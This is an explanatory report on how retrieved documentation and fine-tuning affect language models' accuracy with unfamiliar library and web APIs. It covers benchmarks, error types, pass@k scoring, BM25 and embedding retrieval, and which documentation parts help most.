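# Tool use by language models: how retrieved documentation and fine-tuning on generated code affect accuracy on library APIs

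## What a library-API task is and how accuracy is measured

A language model is a program that continues text, and because its training text includes a lot of source code, it can also write software. Most software relies on code that somebody else wrote. For example, a program that resizes photographs calls an image library, and one that books meetings calls a calendar service. Programs use these libraries and services through application programming interfaces, or APIs. This report uses "API" narrowly to mean a function, class or web endpoint that a program can call, with a fixed name and fixed parameters, and "tool use" to mean a language model writing such calls.

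Library-API tasks are hard because the names are fixed. English allows many wordings of the same request, but a program that calls `concatenate` fails if the library's author named the function `concat`. A model has usually seen each call in a popular library many times. It has more trouble with an unfamiliar library, meaning one that is private to a company, new, rare, or changed since the model's training, because it saw little or none of the library's current form.

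### A small task, done right and done wrong

ndonnx is a Python library for calculating with arrays (grids of numbers) and saving the calculation in ONNX, a file format for machine-learning models. According to ndonnx's *Getting Started*, users of NumPy, the standard Python array library, will find it familiar. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, use it to study how models cope with libraries they have not seen. One of their example tasks asks for a function that multiplies every element of an array by a given number and returns an array of the same shape. A correct answer is short:

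```python
import ndonnx as ndx

def apply_gain(x, gain):
    x = ndx.asarray(x)
    return ndx.multiply(x, gain)
```

The first line loads the library. `asarray` then converts the caller's input, such as a Python list or a NumPy array, into ndonnx's own array type, and `multiply` does the arithmetic.

DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, a coding model with 6.7 billion parameters, left out the `asarray` line and called `multiply` on the raw input. The program stopped with an error because at least one input must be an ndonnx array. Zhang and colleagues had given the model this rule, so missing information does not explain the failure. The mistake would be easy to make from the signature alone, because ndonnx's function list allows an array, an integer or a float in either position of `multiply`. The rule is in a note to the Array API standard's *multiply* entry, part of a convention that ndonnx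 follows.

### Web endpoints and the function calls of chat assistants

A call to a web service has more parts to get wrong than a call to a library function, which has one name and one list of arguments. A web call needs a method and a long address, and its arguments may go in the address, the body, the headers or the query string. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of creating a calendar in Google Calendar. The program must send an HTTP POST request to one exact address, with the calendar's name in a body field called `summary` and the time zone in a body field called `timeZone`. A programmer guessing the field for the calendar's name would probably write `name` instead of `summary`. The open models that Maninger and colleagues tested often invented both addresses and parameter names.

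Chat assistants use a more constrained form of call. In an example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a developer describes a tool named `get_weather` with a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields it accepts. The model replies with the tool's name and a set of arguments, and the developer's application runs the lookup and sends the result back in a second request. According to Anthropic, the model sees only the schema and the returned result, not the tool's code. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same kind of exchange. To write library code, the model has to do more: import the right module, choose among perhaps hundreds of functions, convert values from one type to another and feed the output of one call into the next, all in a program that will run without anyone intervening.

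### Where a model's knowledge of an API comes from

When a model writes an API call, it can draw on its weights and its prompt. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusted, and they hold what the model learned from its training data. The prompt is the text that the model receives with the request.

In retrieval, a search program finds passages in the library's documentation that are relevant to the task and adds them to the prompt. A passage may be a specification (an API's signature and a description of what it does) or a usage example (a short piece of working code that calls the API). To exclude the effect of the search, researchers can give the model the target documentation, which covers exactly the APIs the task needs. They call this the oracle setting.

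Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, here tasks paired with code that uses the library. Private libraries come with few such examples, so researchers use generated code, meaning examples written by a language model. Most fine-tuning in this field uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and train a pair of small matrices beside each of several large weight matrices. LoRA then adds each pair's product to the large matrix. Training only the small matrices takes far less memory than updating the whole model.

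Anyone can download an open model's weights, run the model locally and fine-tune it. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through its service, so customers fully control only the prompt. The baseline in most comparisons is the unaided model, which has no documentation in its prompt and no extra training.

### Types of error

"The code failed" covers several quite different mistakes, and they call for different remedies. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, give every failed solution one of six labels. One is for code that is not valid Python at all. The other five look like this when applied to the array task:

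| Error | Wrong code | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented API | `ndx.scale(x, gain)` | ndonnx has no function `scale` |
| Wrong import | `from ndonnx.extensions import multiply` | `multiply` belongs to the top-level module |
| Wrong arguments | `ndx.multiply(x, factor=gain)` | there is no parameter `factor` |
| Wrong input type | `ndx.multiply(x, gain)`, with `x` a plain list | neither input is an ndonnx array |
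| Wrong surrounding logic | `ndx.sum(ndx.multiply(ndx.asarray(x), gain))` | it returns a single number, not an array |

The wrong-API label also covers solutions that reimplement the intended function instead of calling it, for example with a loop in plain Python. Liu and colleagues use fixed rules to label simple cases, such as syntax errors and names that do not exist. For the rest, they have another language model, GPT-5-mini, read the code and the error trace and choose the label. They checked its choices against those of human annotators.

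The error categories are less distinct than they look in a table. *NovelAPIBench* designates one target API for each task, and the label for an error depends on that target. DeepSeek-Coder's missing conversion is a wrong input type if the target is `multiply`, but a failure to call the right API if the target is `asarray`.

Many of these errors come from patterns learned elsewhere. NumPy converts a list to an array with `array`, while ndonnx uses `asarray`. The ndonnx *Changelog* shows that the library deprecated its own `array` in April 2025 in favour of `argument`, which creates an empty placeholder from a shape and a data type. A model can therefore get this call wrong by following NumPy's usage or by correctly reproducing ndonnx code from 2024.

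### Four ways to score a solution

The easiest measure compares the generated call with a reference solution, without installing the library or running any code. The two can be compared as text or as syntax trees, the structures a parser builds from code, which leave out spacing and line breaks. But this measure can mark correct code as wrong and give failing code a high score. In the array task, the expression `ndx.asarray(x) * gain` is correct but doesn't match a reference that calls `multiply`, while DeepSeek-Coder's failing call matches the last line of the correct program almost letter for letter. Maninger and colleagues rejected scoring by similarity because of misjudgements of this kind.

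Running the code is a better test. Zhang and colleagues report exec@k, which measures how often a solution runs to the end without raising an error. This catches the mistakes in the first four rows of the table but misses the one in the fifth, because summing an array is valid code.

Accuracy is usually measured with tests. The people who write a benchmark supply inputs and expected outputs, and a solution counts only if it passes every test for its task. These tests don't detect when a solution returns the right values without using the library.

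To close that gap, Liu and colleagues wrap the target API in a monitor that records each call while the program runs. The solution must call the target, and the values its calls return must match those from the reference solution in type, shape and content. Where the returned values are uninformative, the arguments must match instead. This check would reject `ndx.asarray(x) * gain` because the code never calls `multiply` by name. It also doesn't compare the program's final output with the reference, so a program can call the target properly, then spoil the result, and still pass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limits. For about 13% of the tasks that reached this stage of their screening, neither returned values nor arguments were informative, so the monitor could confirm little more than that a call took place.

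Web API calls need a modified test because running a model's code could change a live service, such as a Slack workspace. Maninger and colleagues intercept each request before it leaves the machine and compare its method, address and arguments with the expected ones. They also check the request against the service's published specification to distinguish real but incorrect endpoints from ones that do not exist.

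Besides test results, Zhang and colleagues report the share of solutions that call the library at all, the share of the required APIs that a solution uses, and the shares of library calls that go to non-existent functions or violate a signature. These finer measures help explain a score, but none would count the missing `asarray` as an error in the call to `multiply`, which has the right name and number of arguments.

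### pass@k

Models usually produce their output with some randomness, so the same request can yield a working program once and a broken one the next time. Researchers therefore draw several solutions per task and report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled solutions passes all the tests. If a model produces n solutions for a task and c of them pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

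where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k solutions that contain only failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

If n = 10 and c = 3, then for k = 1 there are 10 possible selections and 7 of them are failures, so pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 selections, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 = 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 0.83. It underestimates pass@5 on average because it treats the observed 30% as the model's exact success rate. The benchmark's score is the mean of pass@k over all its tasks.

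Pass@1 and pass@5 are more informative together than either is alone. A model that solves every task in three of its ten attempts has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5 of 92%. A model that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 30% on both. A method for picking out correct answers could improve the first model's results a lot but would not improve the second's. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for a programmer who asks once and uses the answer.

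Papers differ even in how they compute pass@1. Zhang and colleagues average over ten randomly sampled outputs per task, while Liu and colleagues use a single output, generated by always choosing the most probable next piece of text.

### Benchmarks for libraries a model has not seen

A test of unfamiliar libraries becomes outdated once models have trained on those libraries. TorchDataEval, which earlier work used widely, is based on the TorchData library, released in December 2021, well before the training cutoff of most current models. A good score on it may therefore reflect memory. One workaround is to rename the functions of a public library, but the underlying logic stays familiar. Liu and colleagues instead define novelty relative to each model. They keep a task only if the model fails it three times in a row without documentation, and they can repeat the selection for each new model.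 An unaided score close to zero on such a benchmark results from this selection and is weak evidence of the model's ability.

Zhang and colleagues built two fixed benchmarks on libraries first released in 2024. NdonnxEval has 169 tasks for ndonnx, a library of 179 APIs. NumbaEval has 187 tasks for numba-cuda, a library of 725 APIs for programming graphics processors from Python. Five experienced programmers wrote the tasks as plain-language requests, with about nine tests per task, and discarded any request they could not solve themselves with a reference program.

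An NdonnxEval task needs 4.56 different APIs on average and a NumbaEval task needs 6.73, so a modest error rate on each API can become a large one on whole programs. If a model handled each API correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get everything right in about 62% of typical NdonnxEval tasks and 49% of typical NumbaEval tasks. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

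Release dates alone do not prove that a library was absent from a model's training data, so Zhang and colleagues directly tested the three open models in their main experiments, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B. They gave each model only the names of the library and an API, asked for the signature, and counted exact matches over ten attempts. For ndonnx, the best model produced the right signature 0.22% of the time, and its chance of at least one match in five attempts was 1.12%. For numba-cuda, the best figures were 7.32% and 11.55%, both from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of the numba-cuda matches were guesses, since many of the library's functions take a single basic parameter.

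The probe is good evidence that these models had not memorised the libraries, but weaker evidence that they lacked any knowledge of how to use them. The published signature of `asarray` includes a long list of accepted types and three optional parameters, and a programmer can use the function every day without being able to recite them. ndonnx also takes most of its vocabulary from a shared standard, so a model trained on NumPy code can make a fair guess at what `multiply` or `where` will do. A company's in-house library, with its own names for everything, could be much less familiar to a model than either of these two. The benchmarks will also become less useful for testing unfamiliar libraries, as earlier ones did, because both libraries and the tasks are now public.

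Unaided models also score above zero because some tasks can be solved without the library. The programmers who wrote the tasks tried to leave out anything that standard Python could solve alone, but Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote the equivalent functionality themselves. It is hard to tell how much this inflates the scores. On NumbaEval, about 8% of the unaided models' solutions never called numba-cuda, and only about 12% of their solutions passed. In principle, most of the passing solutions could have been programs that didn't use the library.

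## Finding the right documentation

The numba-cuda library has 725 APIs, and a typical NumbaEval task needs about seven of them. Documentation is often too long to include in full in every prompt, so most systems search it first and give the model only a few entries. Slack's specification runs to about 126,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), more than most of the models that Maninger and colleagues tested could take in. Some models can read far more, and a later section covers when a search is worth doing.

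### From documentation to prompt

To make documentation searchable, the developer first splits it into entries. For a Python library, each entry naturally covers one API. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, stored each API's description, parameter list and one example as a single entry. The average entry length ranged from 140 to 309 tokens, depending on the library. Smaller pieces can lose their meaning. For example, a note about a parameter called `axis` is useless without the function's name.

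A program builds an index of the documentation so that it doesn't have to reread every entry for each request. A word-matching index lists the entries that contain each word, while an embedding index stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each entry. When the library changes, the developer updates the index without changing the language model.

The query is usually the user's request as written, though in a code editor it can include the surrounding code. The search program scores every entry against the query and puts the k highest-scoring entries into the prompt along with the task. Recall@k measures how often the needed entry is among those k. For tasks that need several APIs, researchers report the share of the needed entries that the search found. A larger k raises recall but also brings in more irrelevant text.

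### Matching words

BM25 is a scoring formula that search engines have used since the 1990s. An entry earns points for each query word it contains, and rare words earn more than common ones:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

The sum runs over the words t of the query q. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in entry d, |d| is the entry's length in words, and L is the average length of all entries. The constant k₁, often 1.2, limits how much a repeated word can add. The constant b, often 0.75, sets how strongly the formula marks down long entries, which contain more words of every kind. IDF(t) measures rarity:

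IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of entries and n is the number that contain t.

This example uses the array task from the previous section, with the query "multiply every element of an array by a gain", and a library of three APIs with simplified descriptions. Each description has five words after small words such as "by" and "every" are removed and plurals are treated as singulars. Because the descriptions are equally long, the length correction is 1, and a query word that occurs once in a description adds exactly its IDF to the score. The IDF is 0.98 for "multiply" (in one description), 0.47 for "element" (in two) and 0.13 for "array" (in all three). A word that occurs twice adds 1.375 times its IDF, not double. No description contains "gain", so it adds nothing.

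| Entry | Description | "multiply" | "element" | "array" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `multiply` | Multiply two arrays element by element | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 1.76 |
| `where` | Choose elements from two arrays by condition | 0 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| `asarray` | Convert a Python list or number to an array | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

`multiply` ranks first, but the correct program also needs `asarray`, which ranks last because the request doesn't mention conversion. With k = 2, the model would get `multiply` and `where`.

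### Matching meaning

If the user had asked to "scale up all the values", BM25 would have given all three entries a score of zero. Embeddings are meant to handle such rewording. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

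cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The dot product u · v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder maps the reworded request to (4, 3), `multiply` to (3, 4), `where` to (5, 12) and `asarray` to (0, 1). The cosines are 24/25 = 0.96 for `multiply`, 56/65 = 0.86 for `where` and 3/5 = 0.60 for `asarray`, so the order is the same as before. Some retrievers use the dot product alone, which here would rank `where` first, with 56 against 24 for `multiply`, because its vector is longer. An encoder for such a retriever has to learn suitable lengths as well as directions.

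### Three systems from 2022

Many code generators of the early 2020s had a fixed output vocabulary and could not write the name of a function missing from their training data. In *Code Generation for Unknown Libraries via Reading API Documentations*, Washio and Miyao (2022) built a model that could copy names from retrieved signatures. They trained it only on examples that used Python's built-in functions and libraries, then tested it on third-party libraries. It scored higher than a model without documentation on text overlap with the reference code, but it reproduced unfamiliar names properly only when all the retrieved signatures were relevant.

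In *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) divided the work between a retriever and a code generator. The retriever has one encoder for requests and another for API entries, and compares their outputs by dot product. Since private libraries offer no training data, the researchers trained the retriever on about 40 million examples from 31 public libraries, hoping the skill would transfer to private ones. Each example paired a description of some code with an API that the code used and with unrelated APIs from the same library.

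They tested the system on 50 tasks for TorchData, then a new library, and on copies of Pandas and NumPy with renamed functions. Renaming alone cut the pass@1 of Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, from 18.9% to 1.5% on the Pandas tasks. On TorchData, Codex scored 7.2% without documentation, 18.0% with the top two retrieved entries and 25.0% with the target documentation.

Retrieving more entries sometimes lowered accuracy. CodeGen, an open model with 350 million parameters, scored 8.7% on TorchData with one retrieved entry and 6.1% with five, slightly below the 6.7% it scored with none. When volunteers picked the useful APIs from the top five, it scored 8.1%. These gaps are small for a benchmark of 50 tasks, but on both renamed libraries CodeGen also did better with the volunteers' picks than with all five entries.

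Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *DocPrompting*, set out a general recipe that works with any retriever and any code generator. Their best retrievers were encoders that they trained by contrast. For a request q, the documentation entry d⁺ that belongs to it and the entries d⁻ that belong to other requests in the same training batch, the encoder minimises

loss = −log( e^cos(q, d⁺) / (e^cos(q, d⁺) + Σ e^cos(q, d⁻)) )

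The loss falls as the request's vector moves towards the right entry and away from the others.

For Python, Zhou and colleagues used CoNaLa, a set of Stack Overflow programming questions with short code answers. They split it so that every test answer used at least one function absent from the training answers. CodeT5, a small code model, produced 9.0% of these unseen functions without documentation and 18.3% with ten retrieved documentation entries. Given the documentation for the functions in the correct answer, it produced 63.9%, so imperfect retrieval lost most of the possible gain.

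Documentation for a similar but wrong function can also lead the model to make mistakes. One request was to save a table to a file without its column names, which requires `to_csv` with `header=False`. The search returned the entries for `to_csv` and `read_csv`, and the model called `to_csv` with `skiprows=1`, an argument that belongs to `read_csv`.

### Which kind of search works better

Chen and colleagues compared retrievers on 1,017 APIs from four libraries. Polars (330 APIs), Ibis (330) and GeoPandas (119) handle data tables, and Ivy (238) provides a common interface to machine-learning libraries. Each of the four is imported by fewer than 100,000 Python files on GitHub, compared with more than five million for Pandas.

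They made one task per API from the documentation's own examples. The example for `ivy.add`, for instance, defines the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] and adds them. They ran the example to record its result, [5, 7, 9], then removed the line that calls `add` and asked the model to supply it. The query consisted of the remaining code and the expected result.

This method produces many runnable tasks without anyone having to write them, but it makes the search unusually easy. In the main experiments, the stored entry still contained the example that the task came from, so the query repeated whole lines of the target entry. Chen and colleagues did this on purpose, to measure the most that retrieval could achieve.

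The table compares their results with those of the 2022 systems. "Ready-made" embeddings come from an encoder with no further training for the task. Each figure is for the best encoder of its kind. Washio and Miyao matched words with tf-idf, an older method related to BM25, and the others used BM25.

| Query | Source | Measure | Word matching | Ready-made embeddings | Trained embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
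| Code from the stored example (Polars) | Chen and colleagues | recall@5 | 83% | 47% | not tested |
| Code unlike the stored example (Ivy) | Chen and colleagues | recall@5 | 39% | 39% | not tested |
| Plain-language request (Polars) | Chen and colleagues | recall@5 | 31% | not tested | not tested |
| Description of a shell command | Zhou and colleagues | recall@10 | 60% | 47% | 60% |
| Stack Overflow question, unseen function | Zhou and colleagues | recall@10 | 10% | 12% | 56% |
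| Stack Overflow question, unseen library | Washio and Miyao | recall@5 | 19% | 16% | 4% |

BM25 does well when the query and the entry share wording. Across the four libraries, its recall@5 stayed between 0.72 and 0.94, even after Chen and colleagues altered API names or parameters in the stored entries. Recall depended almost entirely on the matching example code, and fell to 0.08 or less on every library when they deleted it.

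A programmer with a new problem will rarely type the same code as the documentation's example. For 133 Ivy APIs with more than one example, Chen and colleagues stored a different example from the one used to create the task, and BM25's recall@5 was 0.39. Even with 20 retrieved entries, no retriever's recall exceeded 0.67. For Polars, they had GPT-4o turn the examples into plain-language requests, and BM25's recall@5 dropped to 0.31, although the retrieved entries still raised the models' pass rates. They tested only BM25 on these requests, so their finding that it is the best retriever applies only to code queries.

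Zhou and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. Their shell-command descriptions come from tldr, a community collection of help pages, whose contributors wrote them with existing commands and manuals in view. People who ask on Stack Overflow often don't know the name of the function they need, and for their questions BM25 found the right entry only a tenth of the time. Ready-made embeddings were hardly better. Training the encoder on about 2,100 questions with known answers and on sentences from the documentation raised recall to 56%. Without the documentation sentences, recall was 29%.

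Washio and Miyao's trained encoder was the best of their three retrievers when the test questions used the same libraries as the training questions, but the worst when the libraries were new. A likely reason this differs from Zhou and colleagues' result is that Zhou's team held back individual functions, not whole libraries, and let their encoder train on the documentation it would later search. A company with a private library has few solved requests to train on but does have the documentation, so it would be sensible to include that text in any training and to check that the trained retriever beats plain BM25.

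### Requests that need several APIs

Each of Chen and colleagues' tasks has one target API, and 60% of the TorchData tasks need only one API. NdonnxEval and NumbaEval tasks usually need several, and search performs much worse on them.

One remedy is to split the request into subtasks and search for each separately. In CAPIR, the system in *Compositional API Recommendation for Library-Oriented Code Generation* (2024), a language model breaks the request into subtasks, guided by examples in the prompt. An embedding search then finds candidate APIs for each subtask, and a language model reranks the candidates from all the subtasks together and picks the final list. To make the examples, CAPIR collects code snippets that call several APIs and has a language model describe each snippet as a whole and the purpose of each API in it. Another system, EpiGen, splits the request and searches for each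 part but does not rerank the results.

Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the required APIs each method found. A plain search returned ten entries per request, EpiGen four per subtask, and CAPIR six per subtask before reranking. All three used the same ready-made encoder.

| Method | NdonnxEval | NumbaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 22.9% | 3.9% |
| EpiGen | 19.4% | 4.8% |
| CAPIR | 18.8% | 10.4% |

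On NdonnxEval, the plain search found roughly one of the four or five APIs a task needs. On NumbaEval, it found about one required API for every four tasks. Ten entries picked at random would cover 5.6% of ndonnx's 179 APIs and 1.4% of numba-cuda's 725, so the search was better than chance, but not by much. Zan and colleagues, whose libraries all had fewer than 200 APIs, had suspected that retrieval would get harder as libraries grew.

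Finding the right entries is also hard because a request describes a result, while the documentation describes the steps, some of which the request doesn't mention. Someone who wants to double every value in an array on a graphics processor has no reason to mention copying the array to the processor's memory (`to_device`) or working out which element each thread should handle (`grid`). Both are routine in numba-cuda programs, as `asarray` is in ndonnx programs. A single query also has to cover several needs at once, so entries that resemble the most prominent part of the request can fill all ten places and leave no room for the others.

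Splitting the request helps with the crowding, which may be why CAPIR found more than twice as many APIs as the plain search on NumbaEval. Splitting doesn't reliably reveal the hidden steps, because a model that has never seen the library may not know they exist. On NdonnxEval, it slightly lowered recall. The models that did the splitting and reranking had only 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues did not try BM25 or an encoder trained on the libraries' documentation. Their results show that common methods fail on these tasks at this scale, but a stronger model might plan the subtasks better.

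### Searching web specifications

Retrieval works far better for web APIs, at least on the existing benchmark. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) reused their 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack and added a retriever. They made one entry per endpoint and copied into it any details about the endpoint that the specification keeps elsewhere, such as shared data types and login parameters. They stored up to five embeddings of each entry, based on different parts of its text, to give a request more chances to match.

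The right endpoint ranked first for 75.7% of the tasks and in the top five for 95.2%. Reranking did not improve these results. Finding the right documentation is easier for these tasks than for those in NumbaEval because each task needs exactly one endpoint and the user names the service in advance, which limits the search to at most 174 endpoints. A language model also wrote the task descriptions from the specifications, which probably made the wording of the two more similar.

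Even with such good retrieval, the open models' average share of correct calls rose only from 13% to 22%. The models invented endpoints 82% less often, but they started adding parameters that the task didn't call for. For example, every Asana endpoint accepts `opt_pretty`, an optional parameter that makes responses easier for people to read, so it appeared in every retrieved Asana entry and many models copied it into their calls. When Maninger and colleagues supplied the correct endpoint in advance, so that retrieval wasn't needed to find it, retrieval slightly lowered average correctness.

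They also built 28 tasks from real code on GitHub. The open models that produced runnable code solved 47% of these without retrieved documentation, probably because the calls were common in their training data. Retrieval made almost no difference to correctness.

The same specifications were more useful as a filter on the model's output. In constrained decoding, a program checks each possible next token and blocks any that would break the specification. On the original tasks, this raised average correctness to 28% without retrieval and eliminated invented endpoints. With retrieval and constrained decoding together, DeepSeek-Coder-33B reached 67%, compared with 58% for an unaided GPT-4o. Maninger and colleagues could not apply the filter to GPT-4o because it is a closed model.

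## Which parts of the documentation help

Some parts of a documentation entry help a model far more than others. In tests by Chen and colleagues, retrieving entries with a description, a parameter list and one example improved the models' performance by 83% to 220%. These gains are relative, so a model that starts at 30% and gains 83% would reach about 55%.

A programmer should expect less than this, because the stored entry usually contained the example the task was taken from. When the search found such an entry, the model could pass by copying the missing line from the prompt.

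### Removing and corrupting parts of an entry

Chen and colleagues deleted one part of the documentation at a time to find out which part produced the gain. Accuracy fell most without the examples and hardly changed without the parameter lists. This is expected given how the tasks were made, because the examples contained the answers and already showed which arguments to pass. Part of the drop also came from failed retrieval, since the retrievers had relied on the examples too.

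The researchers also put mistakes into the documentation entries. The models sometimes coped with typos in a description or with incorrect parameters by relying on their training or on the correct parts of the entry, but wrong names in the example code could mislead them. If the example for `ivy.add` called a non-existent `ivy.sum_of`, a model that copied it would write a call that cannot run, even if the right name appeared elsewhere in the entry.

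### When the example does not fit the task

In 133 of the Ivy tasks, the stored example differed from the one used to create the task, which makes these tasks a better guide to ordinary use. Here the result reversed, and most models did better when Chen and colleagues deleted the example, because the models had been copying it instead of adapting it. The exception was R1-Qwen32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

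One of the functions involved, `conv1d_transpose`, shows how copying goes wrong. It performs a transposed convolution, which neural networks often use to lengthen a sequence. The function multiplies each input number by every number in a short filter, starts each set of products a fixed number of places (the stride) after the previous set, and adds the products that overlap. With the input 1, 2, 3, 4, the filter 1, 1, 1 and a stride of 1, the full result is 1, 3, 6, 9, 7, 4.

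The caller must also choose a padding. In the usual convention, `'VALID'` keeps all six numbers, while `'SAME'` trims the ends to match the length of the input, which leaves 3, 6, 9, 7. Suppose the stored example ends in `'SAME'` and the task expects six numbers:

```python
ivy.conv1d_transpose(x, filters, 1, 'SAME')    # copied: four numbers
ivy.conv1d_transpose(x, filters, 1, 'VALID')   # needed: six numbers
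```

The copied call runs without an error but fails the test. A model without the example has to work out the padding from the expected result given in the task.

Leaving out examples also has risks. The signature in Ivy's *conv1d_transpose* entry contains a slash after `padding`, which in Python means that the caller must pass `strides` and `padding` by position. Writing `padding='VALID'` therefore raises an error. Any working example shows the correct form, but a model with only the signature must notice the slash and apply the rule. The written definition of `'VALID'` is little help either, because it gives the output's shape as `output_shape`, an optional parameter that has no value by default. Two examples, one for each padding option, would make the choice much clearer than one example or none.

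### How NovelAPIBench separates the parts

Chen and colleagues' results depend heavily on how closely the example matches the task. Liu and colleagues wanted a benchmark of newly written tasks where they could supply or withhold each kind of information separately.

They first compared two releases of each of 21 Python libraries, the last one before December 2023 and the latest one. Any public function, class or method that was new, or whose parameters had changed, became a candidate. For two libraries with no release before that date, every public API counted as new. After they excluded some APIs, such as deprecated ones and those with almost no documentation, 2,600 candidates remained.

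The researchers assembled four components for each candidate. The right-hand column describes those for `kaiser_sinc_filter1d`, a function in the diffusers library that builds a filter to remove high frequencies from audio.

| Component | What it contains | For the audio filter |
|---|---|---|
| Name and signature | Full name, parameters, types, default values and a line on each parameter | `cutoff` must be between 0 and 0.5 |
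| Usage examples | Up to three short pieces of code, written by GPT-5-mini from the documentation | Code that builds a filter and applies it to a signal |
| Behaviour description | Prose on what the API does and how it is designed, typically about 290 words | How the filter's shape follows from the desired sharpness |
| Source code | The implementation, without its built-in documentation | 21 lines of Python |

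GPT-5-mini then wrote tasks from this material, normally an easy, a medium and a hard one per API. An easy task needs little more than a direct call. For the audio filter, it is to create a filter with a given cutoff, width and length. A hard task makes the call part of a longer program, which in this example filters several recordings in pieces and keeps every fourth sample. The task descriptions never name the API, so the model being tested must either have learned the name in training or get it from the documentation.

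Each task then had to pass three filters. Its reference solution had to run correctly, the model under test had to fail it three times without documentation, and GPT-5-mini had to solve it at least once in three attempts with all four components in its prompt. The last filter removes faulty tasks, but also some that are hard even with good documentation, so scores with documentation are probably higher than they would be on an unfiltered set.

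For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the main model in the study, the process left 1,670 tasks on 856 APIs from 20 libraries. The second filter removed few tasks because the model had failed about 92% of the tasks it was applied to three times in a row, so the model's lack of knowledge was not just a product of the selection. Some of those failures may have been programs that reached the right result without the intended API, which the benchmark doesn't accept.

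### Examples, signatures, source code and descriptions

Liu and colleagues gave the model the target API's components directly, so these results involve no search. The table shows pass@1 for two sizes of the same model. Each size was tested on the tasks it had failed without help, so the two columns cover slightly different sets of tasks.

| In the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|
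| No documentation | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Behaviour description | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| Name and signature | 43.0% | 57.6% |
| Source code | 50.0% | 56.4% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% | 79.7% |
| Name, signature and description | 46.9% | 60.1% |
| Name, signature and examples | 69.5% | 82.9% |
| All four components | 71.4% | 84.2% |

Usage examples helped all six models in the study (7 to 32 billion parameters) more than any other single part of the documentation. On the 1,405 tasks shared by all six, examples beat the name and signature by 18 to 25 percentage points. Source code was better than the signature for three models and worse for the other three, by margins that ranged from slight to clear.

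The errors suggest that examples work so well because they show both the API's name and its parameters in a form that the model can reuse. Without documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B chose the wrong API, or none, in 83.1% of the tasks. Providing the name alone cut this to 41.9% and raised pass@1 to 20.4%. Adding the parameters then cut argument errors from 19.4% to 6.6%. Examples reduced both kinds of error further. With examples, 88% of the model's answers called the target API, compared with 73% with the name and signature. Of the answers that called it, 76% passed with examples and 59% with the name and signature.

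The score for behaviour descriptions is low (3.2%) largely because of how the test was designed. A solution must call the target API by name, but a description can explain how a filter works without naming the function. When the prompt contained only the description, only 14.0% of the model's answers called the target. In real documentation, the name is at the top of the entry, so a fairer measure is how much the description adds to the name and signature. On tasks shared by the three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, it added 3.3 points at 7 billion parameters, 2.5 at 14 billion and 0.3 at 32 billion. Examples added 24 to 28 points at every size.

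Adding the description and source code to a prompt that already contained the signature and examples made little difference. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the two together added 1.9 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A developer who pays per prompt token could leave both out of most requests.

The advantage of examples over the name and signature fell from 30 points on easy tasks to 14 on hard ones, where an example of the call covers less of the program the model has to write.

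Each of these tasks targets a single API. For programs that combine several APIs, Zhang and colleagues found that models did better with retrieved usage examples in the prompt than without them on all 16 measures reported across NdonnxEval and NumbaEval.

### New APIs and changed APIs

Of the 856 APIs, 688 were new and 168 had changed signatures. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B needed different information for the two groups:

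| In the prompt | New APIs | Changed APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Name and signature | 39.6% | 58.8% |
| Usage examples | 68.5% | 61.2% |
| Both | 69.1% | 71.4% |

For a new API, adding the signature to the examples gained less than a point. For a changed API, it gained ten.

One benchmark task suggests the reason. The diffusers function `get_2d_sincos_pos_embed_from_grid` turns positions in an image into lists of numbers for a neural network. It used to take two arguments, the length of each list and the grid of positions. A later release added a third, `output_type`, and the function now returns a NumPy array unless the caller sets it. The task requires a PyTorch tensor, so the call must include `output_type='pt'`.

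When a library adds a parameter to an existing function, a model that learned the old version can write most of the call from memory and lacks only the new parameter. The current signature always lists that parameter, but an example includes it only if its writer used it. An example without it may make the model more likely to write the old call. For a new API, the model has no earlier version to recall, so a complete example call helps more than a signature.

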